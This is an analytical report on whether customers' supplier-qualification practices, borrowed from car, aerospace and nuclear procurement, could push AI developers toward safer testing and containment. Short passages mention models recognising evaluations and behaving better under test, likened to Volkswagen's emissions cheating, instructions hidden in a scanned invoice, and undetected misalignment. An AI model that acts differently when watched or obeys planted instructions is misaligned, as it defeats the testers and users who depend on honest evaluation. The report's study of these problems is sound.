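# Supplier qualification by customers as a lever on the safety practices of AI developers

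## How supplier qualification works, and what an AI customer buys

Supplier qualification is how a buyer decides whether a supplier may sell to it, and keeps checking whether the supplier still should. Carmakers, aircraft manufacturers and nuclear plant operators all run some version of it. Each keeps an approved supplier list, which records the firms its staff may buy from and what each may supply. Firms that stop meeting the terms are taken off the list.

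The practice is relevant to AI because a handful of developers (the companies that train AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) make the most capable models, while many companies and public bodies pay to use them. If a truck maker can get a foundry to admit auditors, a bank or a ministry might be able to get a developer to show how it tests and contains its models. How reasonable it is to expect this depends partly on how much buying a model resembles buying a part.

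### One brake part

Suppose a truck brake maker needs a machined valve housing from an outside workshop. One such company, Haldex, gives its suppliers a rulebook, the *Supplier Quality Manual* (2025), which covers the purchase from start to finish.

The brake maker first sets its requirements. It sends the workshop a drawing that marks any dimension or process setting that could affect the safe working of the vehicle. For each marked item, the workshop has to show a capability index of at least 1.67. The index is the distance from the average part to the nearest tolerance limit, divided by three standard deviations, so 1.67 means that the limit is five standard deviations from the average and very few parts should cross it. The workshop also needs a certificate from an outside body that its quality management meets IATF 16949, the car industry's standard. For approval, the workshop then submits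 sample parts from a real production run, and it makes no regular deliveries until the brake maker has signed off the samples.

From then on, the brake maker, Haldex, may audit the workshop or the workshop's own suppliers at any time. Its target for defective parts is zero per million, and it rates its suppliers every quarter. When a bad part turns up, the workshop has 24 hours to describe in writing how it has contained the problem, and ten calendar days to report the root cause and the fix. If the report does not arrive, Haldex escalates, and the last step is to phase the workshop out as a supplier.

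The sequence of requirement, approval, audit, monitoring, correction and removal is recognisable across the industry, at least on paper, but buyers vary the order. Volvo Group's *Supply Partner Quality Assurance Manual* (2022), for example, puts an audit near the start. A firm that wants to sell a part with a safety-critical feature must pass a check of its safety management before Volvo awards it any business.

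### Why buyers look behind the product

Qualifying a supplier takes a lot of work for a part like a valve housing. The obvious alternative is to check the parts when they arrive and send back the bad ones, which is roughly how factories worked for a long time. *Cease Dependence on Inspection*, a web page on Curious Cat's management site, describes the old routine of making the goods, sorting out the defective ones, reworking those worth saving and scrapping the rest.

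The best-known case against inspection comes from W. Edwards Deming, an American statistician who advised Japanese manufacturers after the Second World War. Deming argued that inspection comes after the money has been spent and the defect exists. Hunter, in *Inspection is too late*, quotes Deming's 1982 book *Out of the Crisis*: "The quality, good or bad, is already in the product." A firm that wants fewer defects therefore has to change the process that produces them. Hunter gives inspection the smaller role of supplying data on whether a process has drifted and whether an attempted improvement worked.

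Buyers accepted the point but kept full inspection as a fallback for processes they do not yet trust. Under the brake maker's rules, for example, a workshop that cannot reach the required capability index must inspect every part.

Deming's advice on suppliers is harder to reconcile with using qualification as a lever. In his fourth point, as listed in the Institute for Manufacturing's *Deming's 14 points*, he tells firms to stop choosing suppliers on price and to move towards a single supplier for each item, in a long relationship of loyalty and trust. A buyer that follows this advice learns a great deal about its supplier but finds it harder to switch to another.

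An AI customer that runs its own tests on a model before signing a contract is inspecting finished goods. Futurium's *You Cannot Inspect Safety Into a System* extends the criticism to developers' own test suites and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave), though the article promotes a rival technique. The analogy with manufacturing is weakest where Deming's remedy assumes a process that engineers know how to control. Machinists know that a worn tool changes the size of the holes it cuts, but developers usually cannot trace a bad behaviour back to a training step with anything like that confidence. A customer that examined how a model was developed would therefore mostly find precautions to check, such as who tested the model, what contained it during the tests and who monitored it, rather than a process with a known defect rate.

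### Who does the checking

Buyers learn about a supplier's process mainly through audits. The international standard for auditing, which ASQ's *What Is Auditing?* quotes, defines an audit as a "systematic, independent and documented process" for gathering evidence and judging it against set criteria. ASQ, a professional body for quality specialists, sorts audits by who carries them out:

- In a first-party audit the supplier checks itself, using employees who have no stake in the result for the area they examine.
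- In a second-party audit the customer checks the supplier, or hires someone to do it. The two have a contract, and the result can affect what the customer buys.
- In a third-party audit a body independent of both does the checking, often in order to issue a certificate.

Car companies use all three kinds of audit on the same supplier. Huf Group's *Customer Specific Requirements* (2025) passes Tesla's rules on to the parts maker's own suppliers, who must run internal audits and show Tesla the results on request. SMP Automotive's *General Motors Customer Specific Requirements for Suppliers* (2025) sets out General Motors' rules for second-party audits, which require either a qualified lead auditor or a trained internal auditor who has done at least five supervised audits. The rules also require a stated pass mark. A third party issues the IATF 16949 certificate.

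The choice also affects who learns the result. A second-party audit covers what the customer wants to know, and the customer may be the only one who reads the findings. Third-party findings reach more people, and ANSI, the American standards institute, notes that regulators and investors often give them weight, as customers do. A private audit by one large customer, however thorough, may do little to help outsiders verify a developer's safety controls.

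### What reaches the customer

An AI product has a shorter supply chain than a truck, but the buyer sees less of it. *AI Governance through Markets* (Tomei, Jain and Franklin, 2025) distinguishes providers, which create the underlying models, from distributors, which turn those models into products. One company can be both, as OpenAI is with ChatGPT.

Many purchases go through intermediaries, such as cloud platforms and software vendors. For example, a cloud platform may host the developer's model and resell access to a software vendor, which builds it into a program for handling insurance claims. An insurer that buys the program is the enterprise customer, but it may have no contract with the developer and therefore no right to question anyone there.

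The insurer buys remote access to a model. It sends a request to a server, which runs the model and returns an answer. The developer can change the model, the standing instructions that steer it or the filters around it, and can retire a version. Some developers sell dated versions that are meant to stay unchanged for a time, but the customer mostly has to trust that they do. Selling an important product on these terms would be unusual in the car industry. Tesla's rules, as relayed by Huf Group, forbid any change to the manufacturing process of a safety-critical component without approval.

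Customers who download a model with open weights (the numbers that training produced, which the developer has published) are an exception, because their copy does not change. They still cannot see how the developer made the model.

And most of what matters for safety happens in the making. Tomei and colleagues set out the stages:

1. The developer collects and prepares data.
2. It trains the model on that data at length, which gives the model its general abilities.
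3. It adapts the model to particular tasks and fields.
4. It shapes the model's behaviour with human feedback, and does further safety work such as red-teaming.
5. It readies the model for use, for instance by compressing it so that it needs less computing power.
6. It releases the model and monitors it.

A customer encounters only the last stage. It learns about the earlier stages, including the tests before release, from what the developer chooses to publish or agrees to tell it.

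Internal deployment, meaning a developer's own use or testing of its models, including unreleased ones, is even harder for customers to see. An unreleased model with internet access can act on outsiders' systems, whereas a brake maker's experimental valve on a test bench can hurt only the people in the room. Yet a customer making an ordinary purchase has little reason to ask about a model it isn't buying.

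### Safe for whom

A buyer who asks for a safe model could mean one that will not harm the buyer, for example by leaking its files, inventing figures in its accounts or insulting its clients. Or the buyer could mean that the developer will not harm anyone else, whether through the model on sale or one still in the laboratory. Harm to people who are neither the developer nor its customer is called external harm. Almost every question about using supplier qualification for AI safety depends on whether customers will act on external harm.

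For brakes, the two kinds of safety mostly overlap. Volvo Group counts a defect as a safety matter if it could injure drivers, passengers, mechanics, other travellers or passers-by. Passers-by aren't customers, but a brake failure that kills a pedestrian can also lead to a recall and a lawsuit against the truck maker, so the company has its own reasons to protect pedestrians.

Manufacturers have also turned qualification against harm that never shows up in the product. Haldex obliges its suppliers to keep forced and child labour out of their operations, to cut emissions, and to report on conflict minerals, whose sale can fund armed groups. Much of this text dates only from September 2025, although earlier editions already had a code of conduct and a minerals rule. It is encouraging evidence for anyone who hopes that AI customers will care about strangers, with two qualifications:

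- The law stands close behind these clauses. The company ties its demands to European Union directives on due diligence and sustainability reporting, and it is hard to know how much of the effort would survive without them.
- The terms are mostly softer. A defective part starts a 24-hour clock, whereas a supplier that falls short on labour or the environment must take "mitigation actions" and expect a follow-up review, with no deadline stated. The minerals rule is the exception, because a supplier without a current declaration may not sell to the company at all.

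An AI developer can more easily achieve one kind of safety without the other. A model can draft an insurer's letters without a fault for years while its developer runs careless experiments on a successor. No test of the letters would reveal this, and the insurer might lose nothing if an experiment went wrong. A developer with excellent containment can also sell a model that gives bad advice. The two kinds of safety overlap when a model ignores instructions, since it is then both a poor product and a possible danger to others, and there a customer's self-interest should do some good. It is much less clear what would move a customer to pay for controls on a model it will never use.

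### The case for procurement

The fullest proposal for governing AI partly through purchasing is a January 2025 paper by Tomei and colleagues at the AI Objectives Institute, University College London and other institutions. They name four market mechanisms: insurance, auditing, procurement and investors' due diligence. They start from the premise that large companies hesitate to adopt AI because they cannot measure its risks. A developer that reduces this uncertainty should therefore win contracts and attract capital, and its competitors should copy it.

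They express the buyer's side of this in a formula for risk-adjusted value:

RAV = E(X) − λ·σ(X)

E(X) is the expected return from using the AI system, σ(X) is the standard deviation of that return, and λ measures how much the buyer dislikes risk. Suppose two models each have an expected return of 10, with standard deviations of 4 and 2. To a buyer with a λ of 1.5, the erratic model is worth 4 and the steady one 7, so the steady model's developer gets the sale.

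The mechanism is plausible, but E(X) counts only private returns. As the paper acknowledges, it leaves out harm to outsiders unless someone deliberately adds it. Suppose the developer of the steady model also runs a small yearly risk of a serious accident with an unreleased system, and the accident would harm only outsiders. Its model is still worth 7 to the buyer. Legal liability could change the calculation by turning some of that harm into a private cost, but then much of the incentive for safety would come from the law rather than from supplier qualification.

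Nor does secrecy reliably make buyers careful. In a second formula, which they write with investors in mind, Tomei and colleagues let λ vary with the information gap I:

λ(I) = λ₀·e^(s·I)

Here λ₀ is the level of caution with full information, and s is the sensitivity to missing information. People who know less become more cautious if s is positive and bolder if it is negative. The paper plots both cases, at +0.5 and −0.5, but does not estimate which one describes real markets.

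The paper cites very large buyers as evidence that purchasing can shape an industry. The US military, with a budget of $916 billion, imposes security and reporting rules on its contractors, and Walmart and Apple set labour and environmental terms for their suppliers. The paper also uses NASA's Apollo programme as a case study, but this support is weaker than it looks because the account relies on the Federal Acquisition Regulation, which took effect in 1984, twelve years after the last Moon landing.

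Medical devices offer a more instructive comparison. Under the 510(k) process of the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), a manufacturer can bring a device to market faster by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already sold legally. Tomei and colleagues suggest that AI buyers could similarly make contracts easier to get for developers that meet preset benchmarks for risk assessment. They add that such schemes usually require manufacturers to report harmful events after the sale, which keeps them under pressure.

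This is an attractive template for a buyer's checklist, but a developer that dislikes one buyer's benchmarks can often find a less demanding customer. A manufacturer cannot avoid the FDA that way, because the FDA is a regulator. Equivalence is also an awkward test for a new AI model sold on its ability to do things its predecessors could not.

Tomei and colleagues present procurement as a complement to regulation, and do not claim that market forces alone can protect society's interests. They warn that heavy compliance costs can shut small firms out. They also think that none of the four mechanisms will work well until developers disclose information in a standard form. Their table of what to disclose covers training data, energy, computing power, intended behaviour, interpretability, open-source practices and adversarial testing, but not internal deployment.

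## Approving the product before purchase

A manufacturer usually approves a new part in stages. It asks for a certificate covering how the supplier runs its business, then for a full set of measurements from an early example of the part. Carmakers and some aerospace companies also want evidence that the production line can keep making the part correctly. The buyer of a brake part can withhold approval until the evidence meets its own specification. AI customers also collect documents before they sign a contract, but few have such a specification or the power to withhold approval.

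### The certificate

The usual starting point is ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. It covers matters such as how a firm reviews orders, trains staff, controls documents and deals with defects. The firm pays for a third-party audit and gets a certificate if it passes. Aerospace buyers generally ask for AS9100 and carmakers for IATF 16949, which add industry rules to ISO 9001.

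All three standards are in the middle of a change:

- ISO 9001 has a new edition, which ISO (2026), the International Organization for Standardization, launched on 16 September 2026. Global ACI, which coordinates the bodies that accredit certifiers, describes clearer wording and more weight on leadership, quality culture and accountability. From 31 March 2028 certifiers may issue new certificates only to the 2026 edition. Certificates to the 2015 edition stop being valid after 30 September 2029, according to the certifier DNV.
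- AS9100 is still in the edition of September 2016, Revision D, which IAQG (2026), the aerospace industry group that owns it, lists as current in its February register. Companies were still earning Revision D certificates in December 2026, as Halldale's *AS9100 Certification Opens Global Aerospace Supply Chain* shows in the case of the Turkish firm HAVELSAN. The next edition will be called IA9100, and Lube (2026), in *EN 9100 on the Verge of Change*, expected it in late 2026 or early 2027, with more on information security, safety culture and the management of subcontractors.
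- IATF 16949 also dates from 2016 and remains valid, as the certifier Amtivo confirms. The task force behind it, IATF (2026), plans a second edition for mid-2027, with the transition to end when that of ISO 9001 does. It wants stronger rules on embedded software and on suppliers further down the chain. It also hopes to absorb some of the extra requirements that individual carmakers add, which suppliers find hard to keep track of.

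Management standards such as ISO 9001 can last ten years because they cover how a firm manages its work and contain little about any particular product. A rulebook about AI models would be outdated long before then. ISO 9001 does require a firm to meet its customers' requirements, but certification isn't product approval. At a life jacket manufacturer, for example, the auditor would sample procedures and records but not approve the life jackets.

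Buyers treat the certificate as one piece of evidence among several. GKN Aerospace's *Supplier Quality Manual* (2025), for suppliers to its factory in Tallassee, Alabama, requires firms seeking a place on the approved supplier list to send any certificates they need, a conflict minerals form, company details, a tax form and bank details, among other documents. None of the forms shows that the firm can make an aircraft part. Staying on the list depends more on results, including a quality rating of at least 99%. A supplier whose certificate lapses must report it within ten business days and then send evidence every six months that it still complies. GKN Aerospace may remove the supplier, but removal is not automatic.

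### The first article

The aerospace industry checks the part itself through first article inspection. The supplier makes the part with the tools and methods it will use in regular production. An inspector then numbers every dimension, tolerance and note on the drawing, measures or tests each one, and records the result beside the requirement. The report also covers the raw material and special processes such as heat treatment, whose results nobody can fully check on the finished part.

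GKN Aerospace expects the first article report with the first shipment. Each later certificate of conformity, the supplier's declaration that a delivery meets the order, must state that a first article report is on file for that version of the part. When the supplier changes something that could invalidate the inspection, a competent person decides how much of it to repeat. Suppliers must include the cost of the inspection in their quotes, and GKN Aerospace reserves the right not to pay for it if they don't.

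A first article inspection checks one part thoroughly. It shows that the supplier understood the drawing and can meet it once, but not whether later parts will meet it too.

### The approval file

The production part approval process (PPAP) checks whether a supplier can consistently make a part to the customer's requirements throughout a production run. It comes from the car industry, where the main reference is the manual of the Automotive Industry Action Group (AIAG). According to the consultancy Quality-One, it applies to new or revised parts and to parts from new or significantly revised production methods. Aerospace now has its own version, standard 9145, and GKN Aerospace wants suppliers to follow at least the sections on designing and validating the production process.

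The supplier takes its samples from a real production run, normally at least 300 consecutive parts, and assembles a file with 18 elements. The ones that do most of the work are:

- A failure analysis. Engineers list the ways in which the design and each production step could go wrong, and rate how severe each failure would be, how often it might happen and how likely the existing checks are to catch it.
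- A control plan, which sets out what workers measure at each step, how often they do so, and how they should react to a bad reading.
- A measurement study, to find out whether the gauges and the people using them get the same answer twice.
- Dimensions, material tests and performance tests from the samples.
- An initial process study, which is where the capability index comes from.
- The part submission warrant, which the supplier signs. Quality Training Portal, a training firm, describes it as a summary of the whole submission, with a separate warrant for each part number.

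Under the AIAG manual, a supplier should complete every element of the file, and the submission level determines which elements it sends to the customer and which it keeps, according to InspectionXpert, a software vendor. There are five levels. At level 1 the customer gets only the warrant, and at level 2 it gets the warrant with samples and limited data, according to Rockwell Automation. Level 3, the default, adds the full supporting data. At level 4 the customer chooses what it wants, and at level 5 it reviews everything at the supplier's factory.

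The work is routine enough for suppliers to offer it as a set of standard options. Gore's *PPAP (Production Part Approval Process) Overview* quotes customers one week for a level 1 submission and three to five weeks for levels 2 to 4.

The customer can then approve the part, reject it, or give interim approval. Interim approval lets the supplier ship for a limited time or up to a limited quantity while it fixes a known problem, usually under an agreed plan. This is useful when the buyer needs parts urgently. An AI customer could in principle do something similar, for example by letting a model draft letters but not send them until the developer supplies a missing test result.

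### A shaft that passes

The capability index that the brake maker demanded of its workshop turns a sample of measurements into a statement about parts that nobody has made yet. As a formula, it is

Cpk = min(USL − μ, μ − LSL) / (3σ)

USL and LSL are the upper and lower specification limits, μ is the process average, and σ is the standard deviation of the process. Take a shaft that must measure 10.00 mm, give or take 0.05 mm. If the lathe's average is exactly 10.00 mm and σ is 0.01 mm, each limit is 0.05 mm away, so Cpk is 0.05/0.03, or 1.67. If the diameters also follow a normal distribution, about 0.6 shafts per million will fall outside the limits.

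The index uses the nearer limit because an off-centre process is much worse than a centred one. Suppose a worn tool moves the average diameter to 10.02 mm without changing the spread. The upper limit is now only 0.03 mm away, Cpk drops to 1.00, and about 1,350 shafts per million come out too thick.

The supplier can estimate this from a sample of, say, 100 shafts, without making a million. Suppose the average and spread match those in the first example. The true spread could be wider because of sampling error, but at 95% confidence σ is no more than about 13% above the measured value. Even at that limit, the lathe would make only about ten bad shafts per million.

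The engineer gets this figure without seeing a bad shaft, because each measurement shows how far the shaft was from the tolerance limits. The figure also depends on the assumption that the process is stable and the normal curve still holds far from the average, which 100 shafts can't verify. Buyers accept this partly because they know a good deal about lathes, and partly because the control plan should catch a drifting average before many bad parts ship.

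### What the developer writes about itself

The closest thing an AI customer has to an approval file is the system card, a document a developer publishes about a new model. Anthropic and OpenAI publish them with their major releases, and Google publishes model cards. A typical card reports tests of whether the model could help with a cyberattack or a biological weapon, how often it refuses dangerous requests, and whether it deceived the testers. Some include results from outside bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute.

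The system card describes the developer's safety controls in more detail than any other document a customer ordinarily sees, but it is mostly a first-party audit. The developer chooses the tests, runs most of them, decides what to leave out and usually publishes the results on the day the model goes on sale. Under PPAP, the customer chooses the submission level, compares the supplier's file with its own drawing of the part and signs before regular deliveries begin. With a system card, the customer has no specification of its own to compare the results with, and the developer doesn't need the customer's approval to start selling the model.

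Customers can also send sellers their own questionnaires. In 2023 a group of American state and local governments formed the GovAI Coalition, which wrote a FactSheet of 23 open-ended questions for companies selling AI to the public sector. The coalition has since grown to more than 600 public bodies. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines the sellers' answers.

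A research team collected 39 completed FactSheets. Two researchers independently scored the answers from 1 to 3, using a rubric from the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, and then settled their disagreements. The team also interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies.

Vendors did best at explaining what their products were for, with 16 of the 39 FactSheets earning full marks. Twenty-two earned the lowest mark for describing training data, with answers such as "tens of thousands of images". The FactSheets gave no performance results in 21 cases, although 18 of those named a performance measure. Vendors that gave a figure tended not to describe the data behind it, as in the claim of "90% response accuracy based on internal testing". None had used a public dataset, so a buyer could not compare two products.

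The interviews suggest several reasons. The coalition publishes many of the completed sheets in a searchable register, and some vendors saw them as free advertising. One vendor, asked about performance, reported a 70 to 90 percent cut in the time it takes to write a report. Others feared that a competitor would obtain their answers through a public records request. One buyer, a finance specialist in a city government, cared whether the product solved the problem and had no interest in how it worked.

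The supply chain is the most serious obstacle to reaching developers. Many of the vendors had built their products on another company's model and told the researchers that they could not describe training data or model internals they had never seen. A city that questions such a vendor may get an honest answer and still learn nothing about the developer.

Kuehnert and colleagues do find the sheets useful for opening a conversation. One vendor gave fuller answers after an agency made clear that the exercise was not a trap. The researchers advise agencies to follow up with questions, pilots and independent audits, and advise the coalition not to base its quality certification on the sheets alone.

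It is uncertain how far these results apply to a large enterprise customer. The sheets were voluntary and mostly public, and none of the interviewed vendors had more than 200 staff. A bank that sends a confidential questionnaire directly to a developer, with a big contract at stake, should get more information. But the rubric measures how much information is given without checking whether it is true, so the answers could be worse than their scores suggest.

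Agencies learn so little from the sheets that they often fall back on SOC 2 reports and ISO certificates as a rough sign that a vendor is well run.

### What the AI certificates cover

For a SOC 2 report, an accounting firm examines a company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The report must cover security, and the company can add availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, and a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Anthropic and OpenAI both have Type 2 reports, which customers can usually read under a confidentiality agreement.

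The auditor checks, for example, who can log in to the servers and how soon a departing employee loses access. This has some value for outsiders because the same controls make a dangerous model harder to steal. But the company chooses which system the auditor examines, normally the service it sells, so the audit may not cover a research cluster. The criteria do not address whether a model is dangerous or what stops it from reaching the internet during a test.

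ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the AI counterpart of ISO 9001. An outside certifier checks that the company has an AI policy, clear responsibilities, a process for assessing risks and a programme of internal audits. Amazon Web Services announced a certificate for several of its AI services in November 2024, and Anthropic announced its own in January 2025.

This standard requires a company to assess how its AI systems could harm individuals and society, including people who never bought anything from it. The auditor can check that the developer made an assessment, recorded a decision and gave someone responsibility for it, but the standard sets no level of danger at which the developer must hold a model back. The company also chooses which activities the certificate covers, and it can exclude controls from the standard's list if it gives reasons. A certified company can therefore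 still sell an unsafe product. The same criticism applies to ISO 9001, but it is stronger here because AI customers often rely on the certificate alone, whereas car companies make further checks.

The AIUC-1 certification tests the product more directly. It comes from the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that also arranges insurance for AI agents (systems that carry out tasks rather than only answering questions). An independent auditor reviews the seller's policies. Testers attack the agent repeatedly to see whether it leaks data, invents facts or produces harmful output, and they repeat the tests at least every quarter. ElevenLabs, which develops voice models and agents, was one of the early companies to be certified.

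The link to insurance is promising because an insurer that certifies a bad agent may have to pay for it. But the certificate covers the agent on sale, and the seller is often an intermediary. An insurance company buying a claims assistant can learn a fair amount about that product from the certificate, but little about how the developer of the underlying model handles its next model.

The Cloud Security Alliance's *AICMv1.1 Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers (AIC)* (2026) tell an auditor how to examine a company that uses AI. The Alliance is an industry body that maintains a catalogue of AI controls. The auditor confirms that the company's contracts set audit requirements for vendors and that the company does not rely solely on its providers' audits. The auditor also checks whether the company has a procedure for requesting evidence from model providers about their development practices,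 and asks how the company keeps its assurance current when a provider updates or retrains a model.

Manufacturers would call this supplier qualification, but it examines the developer only through documents that the developer agrees to send. Its stated purpose is to reduce security, privacy and compliance risks within the customer's organisation. The guidelines are addressed to customers, and no developer holds a certificate for following them. However, the Alliance runs a separate programme, STAR for AI, in which providers can publish self-assessments against the catalogue.

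A developer that holds all of these certificates could run a badly contained experiment on an unreleased model without breaching any of their requirements. If the customer found out at all, it would be from a system card or the news.

### Testing the model directly

A customer that distrusts the paperwork can run its own tests. It might take a thousand old insurance claims, have the model process them, and compare the results with what its staff decided. This is a good way to find out whether the model is useful, and it will catch common mistakes, but it can't reliably rule out rare ones.

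Suppose the model fails each trial independently with probability p. The chance that n trials all come out clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which a clean run would have only a 5% chance of happening:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. After 1,000 clean trials, the customer can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below 0.3%. If it then sends the model a million requests a year, a rate within that limit could still produce up to 3,000 failures. That would be tolerable if the failures were clumsy sentences in letters that a clerk will read anyway, but disastrous if they were leaked medical files.

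To show that the model matches the shaft's 0.6 defects per million, the customer would need about five million clean trials. A single failure raises the total to about eight million. At one minute per answer, a person would need about 40 working years to mark five million answers. A second model can do the marking, but if it raises a false alarm once in a thousand answers, somebody still has to read 5,000 false alarms. The measurement study in the PPAP file would be worth copying, since a clean run is meaningless if the marker misses real failures.

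From measurements of a hundred shafts, a buyer can estimate a failure rate of around ten per million, because each diameter shows how close the shaft came to failing. A hundred clean answers from an AI model only support an estimate of below 3%, since a correct answer doesn't show how close the model came to leaking a file.

Developers can partly overcome the limits of small tests because they can see more than the model's answer. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025), Jones and colleagues at Anthropic used the probability that a model assigned to a harmful response, even when it did not produce one. They extrapolated from the riskiest prompts in a small test to much larger numbers of requests, and their forecasts held up when the number of requests grew as much as a thousandfold. This is the closest AI has to the capability index used in manufacturing, but most customers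 lack the access or staff to calculate it and would have to trust the developer's figure.

A model is easier to test than a shaft in one respect, because every copy of a given version has the same weights, whereas tool wear can make later shafts worse than earlier ones. The variation comes from the inputs, so the 3/n rule holds only if the trials resemble the requests the model will get in use. Old claims are a reasonable guide to next year's claims, but no guide to an attacker who hides instructions for the model in a scanned invoice, tries a hundred wordings and then reuses the one that works. A model can have a failure rate near zero on ordinary claims and fail almost every time on that invoice. The count of clean trials also restarts at zero with each new version.

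A model may also behave better when it recognises that it is being tested, in which case even five million clean trials would be weak evidence of how it behaves in real use. Needham and colleagues, in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), found that the best model could tell transcripts of tests from transcripts of real use far better than chance, though not as well as people could.

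Car buyers have faced this problem. Volkswagen fitted diesel cars with software that detected the official emissions test and cut pollution while the test lasted. US authorities accused the company of this in 2015, after researchers at West Virginia University had measured exhaust gases on the open road. An AI customer could likewise check a model's answers during ordinary work, but except in a short pilot, it can do so only after buying the model.

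## Auditing how the product is made

Some properties of a manufactured part can't be tested without making the part unusable. The production steps that create these properties are called special processes, and buyers inspect them because they can't fully inspect the finished part.

When a plating shop coats a high-strength steel bolt for an aircraft's landing gear with cadmium to prevent rust, the plating bath also drives hydrogen into the steel, which makes it brittle. The bolt still has the right dimensions and cadmium thickness, and it may well pass a quick strength test, but it can snap hours or days after a mechanic tightens it. The shop prevents this by baking the bolt at about 190 °C for most of a day, typically starting within four hours of plating.

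A buyer cannot tell by looking whether a bolt has been baked. A laboratory can hold sample bolts under load for 200 hours to see whether they break, but this uses up the samples and reveals little about a later batch that went into the oven too late. The buyer needs to go to the factory to see the oven's temperature record and confirm that its sensors were accurate.

Aerojet Rocketdyne's *AR1* (2024), the quality rules that the rocket engine maker attaches to its orders, classifies metal joining, plating, coating, cleaning and water-jet cutting as special processes. It also includes X-ray, ultrasonic and several other inspection methods, presumably because a clean report doesn't show whether the inspection was done carefully. When the drawing belongs to Aerojet Rocketdyne or its customer, only firms on Aerojet Rocketdyne's list of approved processors may do this work.

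### A Nadcap audit

A plating shop may serve a dozen aircraft and engine makers, all with reason to check the same ovens. Since 1990 the industry has had a joint programme for this, called Nadcap. The Performance Review Institute (PRI), a non-profit organisation, runs it on behalf of member companies such as Boeing, Airbus and Rolls-Royce, and carries out several thousand audits a year. An audit of the plating shop would go roughly like this:

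1. Engineers from the member companies, along with some suppliers, sit on a task group for each special process. The group writes the checklist.
2. The shop audits itself against the checklist and fixes what it can.
3. PRI sends an auditor who has worked in the process for years. Over several days the auditor reads the procedures, then follows real jobs through the shop. For the bolts, this means comparing the oven's chart with the time of plating and checking when someone last calibrated the sensors.
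4. The auditor records each departure from the requirements as a major or minor finding. The shop normally has 21 days to reply with the root cause, the fix and evidence of both.
5. A PRI engineer reviews the replies and sends back the weak ones. The task group has the final say on accreditation, so the decision doesn't rest with the person who made the visit.
6. The first accreditation lasts a year. Shops with good records can later go 18 or 24 months between audits.

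This is a third-party audit because the auditor is independent, but the customers have unusual control over it. They write the questions, vote on the outcome and can read the findings. They also keep their own approved supplier lists. Aerojet Rocketdyne prefers Nadcap approval for industry special processes, but the processor must also be on Aerojet Rocketdyne's own list. The company also requires suppliers to show it their Nadcap audit reports, findings and corrective actions.

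Joint auditing does not replace the customer's own audit right, the contract term that lets it inspect the supplier. Under the same rules, Aerojet Rocketdyne, its customers and government representatives "reserve the right to assign representatives for any purpose", including to verify tests and inspections. These representatives may visit the plants of the supplier or its subcontractors "on an itinerant or resident basis", and the supplier must give them "access to all areas essential to complete this task". A resident representative could stay for the life of the order. In AI, customers usually receive a SOC 2 report instead of inspecting the supplier themselves.

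### Nuclear suppliers

Nuclear power adds the force of law. Appendix B to Part 50 of the US federal energy regulations, known as 10 CFR 50 Appendix B, dates from 1970 and sets 18 criteria for the quality of equipment that prevents or limits accidents. One covers special processes and requires qualified people to carry them out with qualified procedures. Another requires that the people who check quality have enough independence from cost and schedule to raise problems. A plant's owner can delegate the work but stays responsible for it, and has to impose the relevant criteria on its suppliers. (The Nuclear Regulatory Commission has been rewriting much of its rulebook since a presidential order of May 2025, so details may change.)

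The utilities audit their common suppliers through NUPIC, a group they formed in 1989. One utility leads each audit and others lend staff, including engineers who understand the product. The team works from a shared checklist based on the 18 criteria and spends several days watching the work and reading records. The lead utility reviews the supplier's response to the findings and decides whether to close them. A team normally returns after three years. The commission's inspectors sit in on some audits.

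Every member can use the report, but each must check that the audit covered what it is buying. If the team audited only a firm's pumps, a utility buying its valves needs more evidence.

### When the supplier won't change

By the late 1980s, American utilities had stopped ordering new reactors, and many manufacturers had dropped their nuclear quality programmes. A relay maker with thousands of industrial customers had little reason to reorganise its factory for a few power stations. An AI customer that buys a small share of a developer's output is in much the same position as those utilities.

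The nuclear industry's answer was commercial-grade dedication. The utility buys the ordinary relay, and its engineers work out what the relay must do in an accident and how it could fail. From this they derive its critical characteristics, such as the voltage at which it switches, how long switching takes and whether it still works while an earthquake shakes it. They then verify each characteristic in one or more of four ways:

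- They test and inspect the relay.
- They survey the manufacturer's controls over that characteristic.
- They watch the manufacturer make or test the relay.
- They rely on the past performance of the product and its supplier, although the regulator is wary of this method on its own.

Whoever does the dedication, whether the utility or a specialist firm, also takes on the legal duty to report defects.

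Software made this harder. In 1996 the Electric Power Research Institute, the utilities' research body, published guidance that sorts the critical characteristics of digital equipment into physical, performance and dependability characteristics. Engineers can measure the first two on the device. To judge dependability, which includes whether the code has hidden faults, they generally have to study how the manufacturer designed and tested the equipment. So even the method for buyers without leverage depended partly on the manufacturer's cooperation. In 2022 the regulator accepted that independent certification to IEC 61508, an international safety standard, could replace some of this work.

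An insurer could dedicate a claims-handling AI model in the same way. One critical characteristic might be that the model never shows one claimant's file to another. The insurer could ensure this with its own software, by giving the model access to only one file at a time. This would be a sensible precaution whatever the developer does, but it only works for harm that passes through the insurer's systems. Dedication can't verify how well a developer contains an unreleased model, because that isn't a characteristic of the product the insurer buys.

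### Is training a special process?

Training fits the description fairly well, since a model can pass every test a customer runs and still misbehave in use. Developers also rely on arguments about process. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues in part that its training was "somewhat unlikely" to have produced pervasive misalignment, in which models pursue goals their developer did not intend, without anyone noticing. The report also lists the possibility that models recognise evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. An outsider would have to examine the training process to check the claim about training.

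The comparison does not hold for what the auditor would look for. To qualify a welding procedure, an engineer welds a test plate and records the current, voltage, speed and filler metal. A laboratory then cuts the plate into strips and bends and pulls them until they fail. If the results are good enough, welders may work within set ranges around the recorded values, and an auditor can check the machine's dial against the documented ranges.

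Nobody has such numbers for alignment training, in which a developer tries to give a model the intended goals and behaviour. The nearest equivalent to cutting up a test plate is to deliberately train a misaligned model and study it. Anthropic counts experience with such training among its evidence. But no one knows how far the results carry over to the next model, which will differ in size, data and method. Unlike a plating shop, which repeats one process thousands of times, a developer changes its process with almost every major release.

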